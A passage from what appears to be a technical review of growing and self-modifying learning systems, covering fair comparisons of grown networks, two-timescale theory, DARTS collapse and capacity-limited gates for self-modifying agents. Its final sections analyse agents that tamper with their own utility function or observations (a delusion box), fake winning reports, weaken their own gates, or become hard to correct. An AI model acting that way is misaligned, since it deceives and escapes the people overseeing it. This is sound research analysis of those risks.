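Another problem with comparisons that include real growth is that the grown network is often larger than the network it is compared with, as in the sleep framework's mathematics test. Kumar and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with a type of unit that doubles the number of inputs to the next layer. They removed between 9 and 31 percent of the units in each hidden layer to give every network about the same number of parameters.

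Many systems also restart the learning rate, or the optimiser's running averages, when they add units, and the restart itself can affect performance a great deal. In the robot experiment, Dohare and colleagues greatly improved the standard agent just by changing two constants that govern those averages. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser at the start of every task, so that outdated averages could not explain the decline they measured. A fair comparison would restart the optimiser at the same times in both networks.

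New units add capacity, but they also start with small random weights. Continual backpropagation shows that introducing such fresh units can restore plasticity without enlarging the network, so a growing network might owe its success to the same effect. If it grows whenever a new task begins, it may also be using information about when tasks change that the network it is compared with lacks. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this in Continual ImageNet, where they reset the output units at each change of task.

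### A fair test

The decisive experiment would compare two networks with the same final size, data and computation, one with all its units from the start and the other growing in stages. Both could learn, for example, 5,000 tasks from Continual ImageNet. The full network would have one layer of 400 hidden units, while the staged network would begin with 100 and gain another 100 after every 1,250 tasks.

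The comparison cannot match both the number of updates and the amount of computation. The staged network has 250 units on average, so with equal updates it uses only about 62.5 percent of the other network's computation. To use the same amount, it would need 1.6 times as many passes through the same images, and so would get more training. The experiment should therefore be run once with equal updates and once with equal computation. If the staged network does better with equal updates, it does so using less computation, but if it does better only with the extra passes, the additional training might explain the result.

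A third network would separate the effect of adding units from the effect of fresh weights. It would have all 400 units from the start but reset the 100 least useful ones each time the staged network grows. If it matched the staged network, fresh weights would explain the benefit. All three networks should use the best available fixed-structure remedy, such as L2 Init, and be tuned with equal effort. The researchers should also store the output weights for a sample of early tasks and retest those tasks at the end, since growth might preserve old skills even if it did not improve learning on new tasks.

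Several published comparisons have part of this design. The table includes results from earlier sections.

| Comparison | Same final size? | Long series of tasks? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradMax: growing against starting at full size | Yes | No | Equal in one case, growing worse in the other |
| RigL: rewired against fixed sparse connections | Yes | No | Rewiring better |
| Dohare and colleagues: replacing units against standard training | Yes | Yes | Replacement better |
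| Kumar and colleagues: L2 Init against replacing units | Yes | Yes | L2 Init at least as good on four of five problems |
| Sleep framework: with and without new experts | No | No | About one point better with them |
| Cortex: new channels against editing old weights | No | Yes, 50 updates | New channels better |

GradMax comes closest to testing this, because it compares capacity added in stages with the same capacity available from the start. But its networks learned one fixed task, so they had no old skills to protect and little time to lose plasticity. Cortex tests growth over a series of updates, where advocates of growth expect it to matter most, but its baseline did not have the extra channels. A version of Cortex with all 800 extra channels present from the first update and trainable throughout would show whether adding them gradually made the difference.

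## How slow the structural process has to be

In the test above, the staged network grows after every 1,250 tasks. A different interval could change the result. If structural changes come too often, the weights have no time to adapt to one structure before the next replaces it, so the agent judges each structure by weights that do not suit it yet. If structural changes come too rarely, the agent spends most of its time with the wrong structure.

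### What the theory guarantees

The mathematics of two linked processes that run at different speeds is called two-timescale stochastic approximation. Vivek Borkar proved its main theorem in 1997. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates it for two lists of real numbers that change together. With *w* for the fast list and *s* for the slow one, the rules are:

*w* ← *w* + *aₙ*[*h*(*w*, *s*) + noise]

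*s* ← *s* + *bₙ*[*g*(*w*, *s*) + noise]

Here *aₙ* and *bₙ* are the step sizes at step *n*, and *h* and *g* give the average directions in which *w* and *s* move. In gradient descent, *h* is the negative gradient of the loss. The ratio *bₙ*/*aₙ* has to shrink to zero, so that *s* moves more and more slowly relative to *w*. In the long run, one can then work out the path of *w* as if *s* were constant, and the path of *s* as if *w* had already settled at λ(*s*), its equilibrium for the current *s*.

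The theorem also requires the following:

- A change in *w* or *s* alters *h* and *g* at most in proportion (the Lipschitz condition).
- The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and its size is limited.
- The step sizes of each process add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
- Both *w* and *s* stay within bounds.
- For each fixed *s*, *w* has a single stable resting point λ(*s*), which also meets the Lipschitz condition.
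- When *w* equals λ(*s*), *s* moves to a single resting point *s*\* from any start.

Under these conditions, *w* converges to λ(*s*\*) and *s* converges to *s*\* with probability 1. The infinite sums allow each process to move any distance to its limit, and the finite sums of squares make the effect of the noise fade to zero. Step sizes of *aₙ* = 1/*n*^0.6 and *bₙ* = 1/*n* meet both requirements. The slow step is then about 6 percent of the fast one after 1,000 steps and 0.4 percent after a million.

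One option is a nested loop, in which the fast process runs almost to convergence before every slow step. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains that giving the two processes different step sizes has much the same effect while both run at once.

An agent that has to keep learning cannot let its step sizes shrink to zero, because it would eventually stop adapting. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) therefore analyses constant step sizes. The size of the fast step controls how much noise remains, and the ratio ρ of the slow step to the fast one measures how far *s* moves in one unit of fast time. Shrinking both steps by the same factor reduces the noise but leaves ρ unchanged.

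How small ρ has to be depends on the problem. Suppose *w* changes at the rate 2*s* − *w* and *s* at the rate ρ(*s* − *w*). Once *w* has caught up with 2*s*, it pulls *s* back towards zero, but while *w* lags behind, *s* can grow. Both settle at zero if ρ is below 1 and spiral outwards if it is above 1. Here, a slow process running at half the speed of the fast one would be slow enough.

### Why structural jumps fall outside the theorem

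In the theorem, *w* and *s* each have a fixed number of values, and *s* moves by ever smaller amounts. Splitting a unit changes that number, because it adds several weights at once. A mask keeps the number constant, but its entries still jump between zero and one, and no choice of *bₙ* makes those jumps smaller.

Ordinary neural networks also violate the condition that there be a single resting point, since their loss usually has many minima. Borkar (2024) extends the theory to such cases but reaches a weaker conclusion. The slow process may have more than one possible direction at each point, and the theorem identifies the kind of set the process approaches but not a single destination. The theorem can therefore guide the design of agents that add or remove parts, but it offers no guarantee for them.

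### Judging a new structure too soon

Suppose an agent's current structure has a loss of 0.30 and has stopped improving. A new structure contains untrained parts, so its loss starts at 0.50 and then follows

L(*t*) = 0.20 + 0.30 exp(−*t*/1000),

where *t* is the number of training steps since the change. The new structure would eventually reduce the loss by a third. After 500 steps, however, its loss is still 0.38, and a gate that compared the two structures at that point would reject it. It overtakes the old structure only when exp(−*t*/1000) falls to one third, after 1000 × ln 3, or about 1,100 steps.

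A short trial also favours structures that learn quickly. If a third structure's loss followed 0.28 + 0.05 exp(−*t*/100), it would be 0.28 after 500 steps. The gate would accept this structure and reject the one that would have ended up much better.

The agent could try to predict the final loss from the early part of the curve. With exact readings at 0, 250 and 500 steps, it can recover the limit of 0.20. But if the middle reading is too low by 0.01, the same calculation gives 0.33, and the agent still rejects the better structure.

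Growing the network without changing its output, as Net2Net does, can shorten the wait. The new structure would then start at 0.30 and, if it improved at the same rate, would be ahead from the first step. But its lead would be only about 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.04 after 500, so the minimum trial length would depend on how small a difference the test could detect.

The interval has an upper limit too if the task changes every 5,000 steps and the new structure helps only with the current task. An agent that switches immediately performs worse for the first 1,100 steps and needs about 2,820 steps to make up for this. If the task changes sooner, the switch does more harm than good. Trying out the new structure on a copy avoids the initial drop in performance but requires training two networks, and the agent benefits only during the steps that remain after the trial. The total reduction in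 loss over those steps is 292 after a trial of 1,100 steps, 187 after 3,000 and zero after 5,000.

### Learning structure and weights side by side

In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) avoided jumps during the search by making the choice of structure continuous. Their method, differentiable architecture search, designs a cell, a small network that is repeated to build a larger one. Even a small search can involve about 10¹⁸ possible structures (*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, 2026), so training each one separately is infeasible.

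Each connection in the cell needs an operation. The options include a convolution, which applies trained filters across an image, and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged and has no weights. During the search, every connection uses a mixture of all the options. The share of option *o* is

exp(α*ₒ*) / Σ exp(α),

where each option has its own structural parameter α and the sum covers all of them. Three options with α = 0 have equal shares. If α for the skip connection rises to 1, its share becomes 58 percent and the other two fall to 21 percent each. At the end, DARTS keeps the options with the largest shares, discards the rest and trains the resulting network from scratch.

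Ideally, DARTS would find the best weights *w*\*(α) for each setting of α and choose the α that gives the lowest loss on validation data. That would mean training the network almost to convergence before every structural step. Liu and colleagues instead alternate single steps of the two processes and replace *w*\*(α) with

*w* − ξ∇L_train(*w*, α),

the weights after one more training step of size ξ. A cheaper, first-order version sets ξ to zero and treats the current weights as if they were already the best ones. *Λ-DARTS* (2022) describes the first-order version as the more widely used.

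Liu and colleagues use a small example to show why waiting for the weights to finish training is not always enough. The training loss is (*w* − α)² and the validation loss is α*w* − 2α + 1. After full training *w* equals α, so the validation loss becomes (α − 1)² and the best choice is α = 1. But the first-order version holds *w* fixed when computing the gradient for α, which gives *w* − 2. It therefore stops at *w* = α = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0.

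Slowing down α would not help. With suitable step sizes, this example meets all of Borkar's conditions, so the theorem guarantees that the first-order version converges to the wrong answer. The one-step correction partly accounts for how the weights will respond. It leads to α = 2/(1 + 2ξ), which is 1.67 for ξ = 0.1 and exactly 1 for ξ = 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, the correction reduced the test error from 3.00 to 2.76 percent, compared with 3.29 percent for a random search. It also lengthened the search from one and a half days to four on one graphics processor. Using separate data for structural decisions seems to have mattered more. When Liu and colleagues fitted α and the weights to the same data, the error rose to 3.56 percent with simultaneous updates and 4.16 percent with alternating ones. They suspect that the structure had overfitted the training data.

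### The collapse towards skip connections

DARTS can do worse the longer it runs. When a long search selects too many skip connections, performance suffers, which *DARTS+* (2019) calls "collapse". In the *Fair DARTS* (2019) experiments, skip connections accumulated after about 20 epochs and in one extreme case made up five of the eight operations. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) found a strong correlation between the share of skip connections and the test error.

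*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search method DARTS produced poor structures in all 12 combinations of four sets of options and three image datasets. Three of the sets were simplified versions of the one in the original search, which should have made the problem easier. The fourth offered a choice between a convolution and pure noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of eight operations. In another search, with only 81 possible structures that had all been evaluated beforehand, DARTS came close to the best one but moved away from it after about 40 epochs.

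Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, offer an explanation that matches the worked example. They prove that, while the structure is fixed, each training step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ/4, where η is the step size. The rate λ depends on products of the squared shares of the skip connections along paths through the cell. If a path has two skip connections, raising both their shares from 33 to 58 percent increases that path's contribution about ninefold. More skip connections therefore allow faster learning, and DARTS favours them because it evaluates structures while the weights are still changing.

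The proof applies to very wide networks and gives only a minimum speed, so it does not show that every real network behaves this way. But Zhou and colleagues also replaced randomly chosen convolutions with skip connections in a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the network learned faster with more replacements. Their remedy penalises skip connections more heavily than other operations and directs the search toward deeper paths.

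Zela and colleagues point to the curvature of the validation loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as α changes. Keeping one option and discarding the rest makes α jump, which can do more damage where the curvature is high. Curvature and test error had a correlation of 0.87 across 24 structures. Stronger regularisation of the weights during the search kept the curvature low and improved the results. Zela and colleagues doubt that failed optimisation is the cause, because the validation error of the mixed network converged in every case they plotted.

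This does not rule out the explanation based on learning speed. The mixed network can keep improving while the search shifts towards options that learn quickly, and the harm may appear only when DARTS discards the other options.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *iDARTS*, blame the one-step gradient. The exact gradient for α depends on the inverse of the training loss's curvature, which DARTS in effect replaces with a constant. Their method allows many weight updates before each structural update and approximates the inverse with a series of *K* extra terms. Near a well-behaved minimum, each extra term multiplies the bound on the error by 1 − γμ, where γ is the step size and μ is the smallest curvature. With γμ = 0.1, ten extra terms reduce the bound by about 65 percent. The resulting structures did much better than those from DARTS, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the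 longer wait contributed, because the method also improves the gradient.

Other researchers blame the competition between operations or the final selection. *Fair DARTS* argues that a skip connection and a convolution can work well together, but the shared total makes them compete, and the selection then discards the convolution. *DARTS-* (2020) adds a separate skip connection beside each mixture and gradually fades it out, so the one in the mixture loses its unfair advantage. The survey *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023) describes work in which skip connections became a problem only when the selection relied on α. If that is right, the agent could keep the fast structural updates and change only how it makes the final choice.

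### Schedules, maturity thresholds and triggers

A fixed schedule is the simplest way to time structural changes. RigL rewires every 100 updates, and Ravichandran and colleagues rewire every 500. The interval alone may not show how much new evidence each decision uses. In Ravichandran and colleagues' network, the running record of activity keeps 99.99 percent of its old value at each step, so 95 percent remains at the next rewiring. The margin by which a silent connection must beat an active one probably does more to prevent constant switching than the interval does. Their comparison with fixed wiring tests whether rewiring helps but doesn't show how often it should happen.

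A maturity threshold sets a minimum age that each part must reach before it can be removed, such as the 1,000 updates in Dohare and colleagues' 100-class experiment. The network can then change often while each new unit has time to become useful. That threshold would be slightly too low for a unit that needed 1,100 steps to become useful, as the structure in the worked example does.

Triggers respond to the state of learning. Cascade-correlation, for instance, adds a unit when training stalls. In the worked example, a rule that defines a stall as an improvement of less than 0.001 over 100 steps would wait about 3,350 steps after the change before allowing another. If the new structure learned twice as fast, the wait would fall to about 2,000 steps without anyone adjusting the schedule.

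But a stall can have several causes. Dead units can also stop a network from improving, in which case replacing them might work as well as adding new units. In the parity task described earlier, a trigger based on training loss could have changed the structure during the delay before the network learned the rule, even though the network only needed more training.

Zela and colleagues compared a fixed schedule with a trigger, though one that ends the structural search rather than starting growth. Standard DARTS searches for 50 epochs. Their version tracks the curvature, averaged over several epochs, and stops if it rises by more than a third within five epochs. It then returns to the structure from five epochs earlier. The table gives test error in percent, averaged over three runs, for two of the three datasets.

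| Set of options | CIFAR-10, fixed length | CIFAR-10, trigger | House numbers, fixed length | House numbers, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations per connection | 4.66 | 3.05 | 9.88 | 2.80 |
| Convolution or skip | 4.42 | 3.41 | 3.69 | 2.68 |
| Convolution, skip or no connection | 4.12 | 3.71 | 4.00 | 2.78 |
| Convolution or noise | 6.95 | 4.17 | 2.90 | 2.55 |

The trigger lowered the average error in every case, though the CIFAR-10 difference in the third row was smaller than the variation between runs. A shorter search of fixed length might also have stopped before the collapse, so the comparison does not show that the timing has to respond to curvature. Zela and colleagues also tried resuming the search from the earlier point with stronger regularisation, which beat standard DARTS on most of the 12 combinations.

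A rise in curvature can be a false alarm. In *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020), a search with added random noise produced good structures even though the curvature rose, and stopping when the trigger indicated gave worse ones. *DARTS-* makes a related objection that using such indicators avoids collapse but explores fewer structures.

Some direct evidence about intervals comes from the sleep framework, where models did worse when their slowest block updated more often. Behrouz and colleagues also warn that forgetting can occur when all the blocks update on the same step. They assume that each interval is a multiple of the next shorter one, so whenever the slowest block updates, all the others do too. Lengthening the slowest block's interval makes these shared updates rarer but cannot eliminate them.

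## When growth without a limit destroys the ability to learn

A well-timed structural change can still do harm, because a structure with more capacity needs more data. If a structure can fit any set of labels, it can match its training examples perfectly and still do no better than guessing on new ones. Wang and colleagues studied how far an agent can change itself before it loses any guarantee of learning. They released their paper in October 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* and published a revised version under a new title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

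### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee is called PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct". It assumes that all examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A set of functions is PAC learnable if a learner can, with high probability, get close to the lowest error in the set from some fixed number of examples. That number can depend on how close and how probable the result has to be, but it must be enough for every distribution.

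For two labels, a set is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension (the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way) is finite. If the dimension is *K*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error measured on *n* examples differs from the true error by at most about

ε = √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

for every function in the set at once. The exact formula has a constant in front, which the examples below take as 1. With 150 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.18 for polynomials of degree 1 (*K* = 2) and 0.48 for polynomials of degree 30 (*K* = 31). Low measured error is therefore much weaker evidence for the more complex polynomials.

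### Five kinds of self-change

Wang and colleagues distinguish five things that an agent might change about itself.

| Kind of change | What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it learns | Using a different step size |
| Representational | Which functions it can learn | Raising the degree of a polynomial |
| Architectural | How its parts fit together | Adding a layer, an expert or a memory |
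| Substrate | What kind of machine it runs on | Moving to a machine with a small fixed memory |
| Metacognitive | Which changes it tries and accepts | Adopting a stricter gate |

An architecture determines the set of functions that a learner can produce by adjusting its weights, and the learnability guarantee depends only on this set. A change of architecture can therefore be treated as a change of representation. Widening a network and raising the degree of a polynomial, for example, can both be analysed by how much they enlarge the set.

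Algorithmic changes, such as tuning the step size, do not change the set of functions the agent can represent, whereas tuning the width or the number of experts does. A better optimiser therefore cannot make a set with infinite VC dimension learnable. If the dimension is finite, the guarantee still holds after a change of training method, as long as the new method still finds the function with the lowest training error.

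Moving a learner between general-purpose computers affects only speed and cost, but moving it to a machine with a fixed memory can make learning impossible, even for a very simple set of functions. One such set contains the rules "plus if *x* is at least *k*", where *k* can be any whole number, and has a VC dimension of 1. A learner with ten bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states, so it can represent at most 1,024 of these infinitely many rules.

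Metacognitive changes mostly determine which other changes go ahead. A strict rule for accepting changes can keep an agent within a learnable set that it would otherwise leave.

### One bound on everything within reach

The main theorem is about the set of all functions that can be represented by the structures an agent could reach by following its own decision rule. The agent keeps a learning guarantee that holds for every distribution if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension.

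A finite dimension is enough because the agent always ends up with a function from the pool, whatever changes it made. The formula for ε applies to every function in the pool at once, and enough examples make ε arbitrarily small.

If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough. Suppose the learner receives 1,000 examples. The functions in the pool can label some set of 2,000 points in every possible way. Suppose the examples come from those points and a coin flip decides each point's label. At least 1,000 of the points are missing from the examples, and the learner can only guess their labels, so its expected error is at least 25 percent. Yet some function in the pool labels all 2,000 points correctly. The same construction works for any number of examples.

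The revised version of the theorem limits the pool of structures as a whole, because limiting each structure separately, as the 2025 version did, is not enough. For example, each structure might represent only one function, which labels a fixed list of points plus and everything else minus. Each structure then has a VC dimension of zero, but if there is a structure for every possible list, an agent that chooses its structure after seeing the data can memorise any labels.

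Many of the systems described earlier meet this condition automatically. RigL, Jin and Li's networks and the sleep framework with a fixed reserve of experts all stay within a larger network of constant size. Cortex widens the network at every structural update and has no such limit.

### How useful changes can add up to a harmful one

Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent can cross the boundary through changes that each increase its utility. They assume that the agent can always enlarge its structure without fitting the data worse, and that its utility includes a reward for capacity.

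For example, the utility of a polynomial of degree *d* could be 0.9 times its training accuracy plus 0.1 times *d*/(*d* + 1). Even with perfect training accuracy, going from degree 10 to degree 11 raises utility by about 0.0008. An agent that accepts every provable gain, as a Gödel machine does, would take this step and every later one. Its capacity would grow without limit even though its utility would never exceed 1.

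The reward for capacity is a strong assumption, since designers usually discourage size. For example, the model evidence used in active inference subtracts a penalty for complexity. An agent without the reward might accept only changes that improve its training accuracy. With 150 examples, accuracy can take only 151 values, so the agent could make at most 150 such changes. That limit gives little protection, because a structure that had grown that many times might be able to memorise every label, and more examples would allow more changes. Wang and colleagues point out that any policy permitting increases in capacity can cross the boundary unless something caps them.

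The same thing could happen to a coding agent. It might replace a single attempt with a cycle of writing, testing and repairing code, then add templates, a planner and a new rule for choosing its next edit. Each change could improve its score on the tests it can see. But together, the changes could let it produce too many different programs for those tests to separate the good ones from those that pass by luck.

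### The two gates

To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose that a change must pass two gates:

1. On validation examples that played no part in training, the new structure's error must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.
2. The new structure must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose functions together have a VC dimension of at most *K*.

The first gate uses 2ε because the old structure's measured error may be too high by ε and the new one's too low by ε, so an apparent gain of 2ε could be entirely measurement error. The extra margin τ ensures that, with high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ.

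The table shows how large the measured gain has to be before adding τ, with δ = 0.05.

| Capacity cap *K* | Validation examples | ε | Required fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.028 | 5.7 points |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.073 | 14.6 points |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.317 | 63.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | Impossible |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.032 | 6.3 points |

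With a cap of 50 and 10,000 validation examples, an agent that starts with an error of 30 percent could make at most two changes. With a cap of one million and the same examples, the gate rejects every change because it requires error to fall by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

In return, the agent can test any number of changes on the same validation examples, provided its designers fix the family, the cap and the margins before seeing those examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single change chosen in advance and tested on 10,000 fresh examples would need a gain of only about 3 points, but the agent would then need new examples for every change.

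The first gate would block almost every change in existing systems. With the 500 hidden problems that Zhang and Li's SelfWrite used, the formula requires a gain of 15.5 points even if *K* is zero, while SelfWrite's largest gain was 1.2 points. Some of SelfWrite's gains may have been real, so the gates can block real improvements as well as false ones.

They do not guarantee a good final structure either. The theorem shows that the agent will come close to the lowest error its final structure allows, but a different structure in the family might have allowed a much lower error. The theorem would hold even for an agent that rejected every change to its structure.

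The rule that applies the gates has to be protected from the agent, like any evaluation of a self-modifying agent. It must stay fixed, or change only in ways that keep the same limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that guarding the rule with another rule leads to a regress, which they do not fully solve.

### Measuring the capacity of an agent

The second gate needs a computable upper bound on capacity. The bound has to cover the whole family and remain valid when an agent changes several parts at once. Wang and colleagues consider finding such a bound an open practical problem.

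For an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites code around a frozen model, code length gives one valid limit. A set of *N* functions has a VC dimension of at most log₂ *N*. If the code can be at most 10,000 bytes (80,000 bits) and each program counts as one fixed function, the set of all possible programs has a VC dimension of at most about 80,000, however the agent gets from one program to another.

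The limit is far too loose to be useful. Reducing ε to 0.073 would take about 15 million validation tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's search on Polyglot used 50. The calculation must include every program of that length, although most are useless and the agent would never write them. A tighter measure would need to account for which programs the agent is likely to produce.

### The experiments

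Wang and colleagues tested the gates on artificial data. In the first experiment, the agent could raise the degree of a polynomial classifier step by step from 0 to 30. It had 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and 1,000 test examples, and random noise flipped 35 percent of the labels. They ran the experiment five times and compared the two gates with looser rules, one of which accepted any increase in capacity that did not raise the training loss. That rule does little to limit growth, because a higher-degree polynomial can nearly always match the fit of a lower-degree one.

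The settings limit what this experiment can show about the capacity cap. The cap was 31, which is the VC dimension of a degree-30 polynomial in one variable. By that count, it would not have excluded any of the candidates, so the validation gate alone determined which were accepted.

The validation gate was also very strict for this problem. With a cap of 31 and 60 examples, a constant of 1 would give ε = 0.75, and no change could pass. The experiment used a constant of 0.10, which gives ε = 0.075 if it enters the formula in the same way, so a change must gain about 15 points before adding τ. But with 35 percent of the labels flipped, no classifier can have a true error below 35 percent, and always predicting the more common label gives an error of at most 50 percent, so the largest real gain was about 15 points. The experiment can show how refusing changes limits overfitting, but it is a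 poor test of whether the gates allow useful growth.

The second experiment kept the set of functions fixed and varied only the amount of training. It used 500 training examples, flipped 20 percent of the labels, and ran 20 times. One policy trained for 50,000 steps. The other stopped when its step sizes added up to 2.5, which takes 250 steps at the initial step size of 0.01.

This limit comes from a theorem about the gap between test error and training error. If the step sizes add up to *M*, the expected gap is at most

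(2*LG*/*m*) *M* exp(β*M*),

where *m* is the number of training examples, and *L*, *G* and β limit how sharply the loss and its gradient can change. If all three are 1, the bound is 0.12 after 250 steps and exceeds 1 after about 410. Beyond that point it says nothing, although training may still be going well. Stopping early in this way is an old method of preventing overfitting, and it applies to the fast process. Neither experiment tested a network that grows.

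### Why large networks can still learn

Large neural networks generalise far better than VC bounds suggest, which is the most obvious objection to the argument. A validation gate based on these bounds would reject nearly any change to a network with a million parameters, yet engineers successfully train networks thousands of times larger. Wang and colleagues accept this and attribute the success to helpful tendencies in training, suitable architectures and regularities in real data. Their theorem concerns the worst possible distribution, so an agent that crosses the boundary loses a guarantee covering every distribution but may still learn well on the data it meets.

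Even in theory, a learner can sometimes succeed without a fixed limit on its growth. The set of polynomials of all degrees has infinite VC dimension, but a learner that penalises high degrees can still learn any polynomial in it. The number of examples it needs depends on the polynomial. Statisticians call this nonuniform learnability.

The two gates also allow the cap to rise as data accumulate. If the cap is the square root of the number of examples, then 10,000 examples give a cap of 100 and an ε of about 0.10, and a million examples give a cap of 1,000 and an ε of about 0.03. Structure can therefore keep growing as long as data grow faster, although each guarantee applies to only one sample size. If a network adds capacity in proportion to new data, the ratio of capacity to data doesn't improve, so this bound doesn't either.

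Tests of self-modifying agents on new tasks give some reason for optimism. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compared a starting agent with later versions on benchmarks not used to select them. The improvements carried over to these benchmarks, and some of the largest were in weather forecasting, which the selection tasks did not cover. Progress between the strongest versions was uneven, which is unsurprising when selection averages over very different tasks.

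*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports a similar result for a coding agent that changed its scaffolding but not its model's weights. Agents developed on Polyglot also improved on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual without further adaptation. The study concludes that the agents had learned reusable ways of working instead of fitting quirks of Polyglot.

Both results count against the view that self-chosen changes mostly overfit. They do not contradict the theorem, because a limited search finds only a small part of what an agent could reach, and an agent that succeeds on several benchmarks could still fail on another distribution. An agent that continued for years on the same tests would have many more chances to overfit them.

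*SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) separates improving an agent from judging it more cleanly. It generates the held-out tasks first and rejects duplicates when it creates the tasks for improvement. All methods start with the same language model and adapt its scaffolding over a series of text-based tasks. When a method proposes a change, the benchmark runs the old and new agents on the same task and returns both results. The held-out tasks are not used to decide whether to accept the change. However, one task is far too little evidence for the validation gate, so a method that relied on this comparison alone could easily accept a change that did better by luck.

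### When the data are not independent

The theorem assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution, which is a more serious problem for agents that learn continually. An agent's successive observations usually resemble each other, its actions affect what it sees next, and its tasks change.

Repetition can leave a validation set with far fewer independent examples than its size suggests. Suppose 10,000 validation frames come from 100 games, and all the frames from one game are almost identical. The agent then has closer to 100 independent examples than 10,000. With a cap of 50, ε rises from 0.073 to 0.73, and the gate should reject every change. If the agent still used 10,000 in the formula, it could accept changes on far weaker evidence than the theorem requires.

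Changing tasks pose a different problem. A new structure might reduce error on this month's tasks by 20 points but increase it on next month's, and the guarantee would apply only to this month's. Wang and colleagues suggest that a limit on reachable capacity could still be useful, but other kinds of data would require different proofs and further assumptions, such as how quickly the distribution changes.

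### Capacity and correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the comparison between capacity and data to human corrections. They call an agent teachable if it can still absorb new information and corrections after any self-modification its rules permit. If its capacity grows too large for the amount of corrective feedback, it may treat each correction as a special case. For example, an agent that receives 200 corrections about handling private data could memorise those 200 cases without changing how it handles any others.

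Capacity alone does not determine whether an agent will lose the ability to learn. Language models with billions of parameters often generalise from far fewer corrections than a VC bound would require. An agent can also become hard to correct without growing. Wang and colleagues warn that it might discard functions that do not improve its current reward but that people would need to correct it later, or give less weight to human feedback.

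They compare this danger to loss of plasticity, as studied by Dohare and colleagues, but the theorem does not cover that case. It assumes that a learner finds the function with the lowest training error in its set, and a network full of dead units fails to do this. Dohare and colleagues' networks became much worse at learning during Continual ImageNet, even though they kept the same units and connections throughout. Their VC dimension therefore never changed, so a cap on capacity would not have helped.

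Wang and colleagues therefore propose testing the ability to learn directly, by giving an agent a small batch of corrections after each change and measuring how far its behaviour shifts. They also suggest reserving some capacity for corrections, such as a set of weights that ordinary training cannot use. In a small experiment on artificial data, they found that corrections could become less effective while visible performance stayed almost the same, so a gate that measured only performance would not have detected the change.

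## Whether aims and safeguards survive structural change

An agent that changes its own structure may still be able to learn but lose the aims its designers gave it, or safeguards such as refusing to write malicious software. Theorists have mostly studied aims in idealised agents that choose their own changes. Most experiments concern safeguards in agents built around language models.

### When a rational agent keeps its aims

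*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that can rewrite itself at any time. Its utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Each action can also select the policy or utility function the agent uses next.

They prove that the agent will make only harmless changes to itself if it meets two conditions. It must judge the future by its present utility function, and it must foresee how each change would affect its later behaviour. Such an agent gives an action *a* the value

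*Q*(*a*) = E[*u* + γ*V*(π′)].

Here *u* is the utility of the current step, γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and π′ is the policy that *a* puts in place. *V*(π′) is the expected total utility of following π′ from then on, still measured by the present utility function.

In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a certain command, with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a steady utility of *x* per step is worth 10*x* in total. The agent expects 0.6 per step if it keeps trying to win and, measured by its original utility function, 0.1 per step if it stops. The table compares three kinds of agent.

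| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present utility, foreseeing its changed behaviour | 6 | 1 |
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility, assuming its behaviour will stay the same | 6 | 6 |

The realistic agent keeps its utility function, while the hedonistic agent replaces it. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might replace its utility function by accident. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a realistic agent because, as he explains in *Goedel Machines*, it can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current one.

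The theorem assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows how its actions would change it. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it always report a win.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study that kind of tampering by giving agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its own observations. They argue that a reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward, and that agents seeking a fixed goal or correct predictions would use it too. An agent seeking knowledge would not, because invented observations would teach it little about the world. If the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent can come to behave exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code.

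A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), introduces the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it as offering an agent an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything afterwards except a default action. An agent that maximises utility would accept, so an agent can keep its utility function and still lose the abilities that make it useful.

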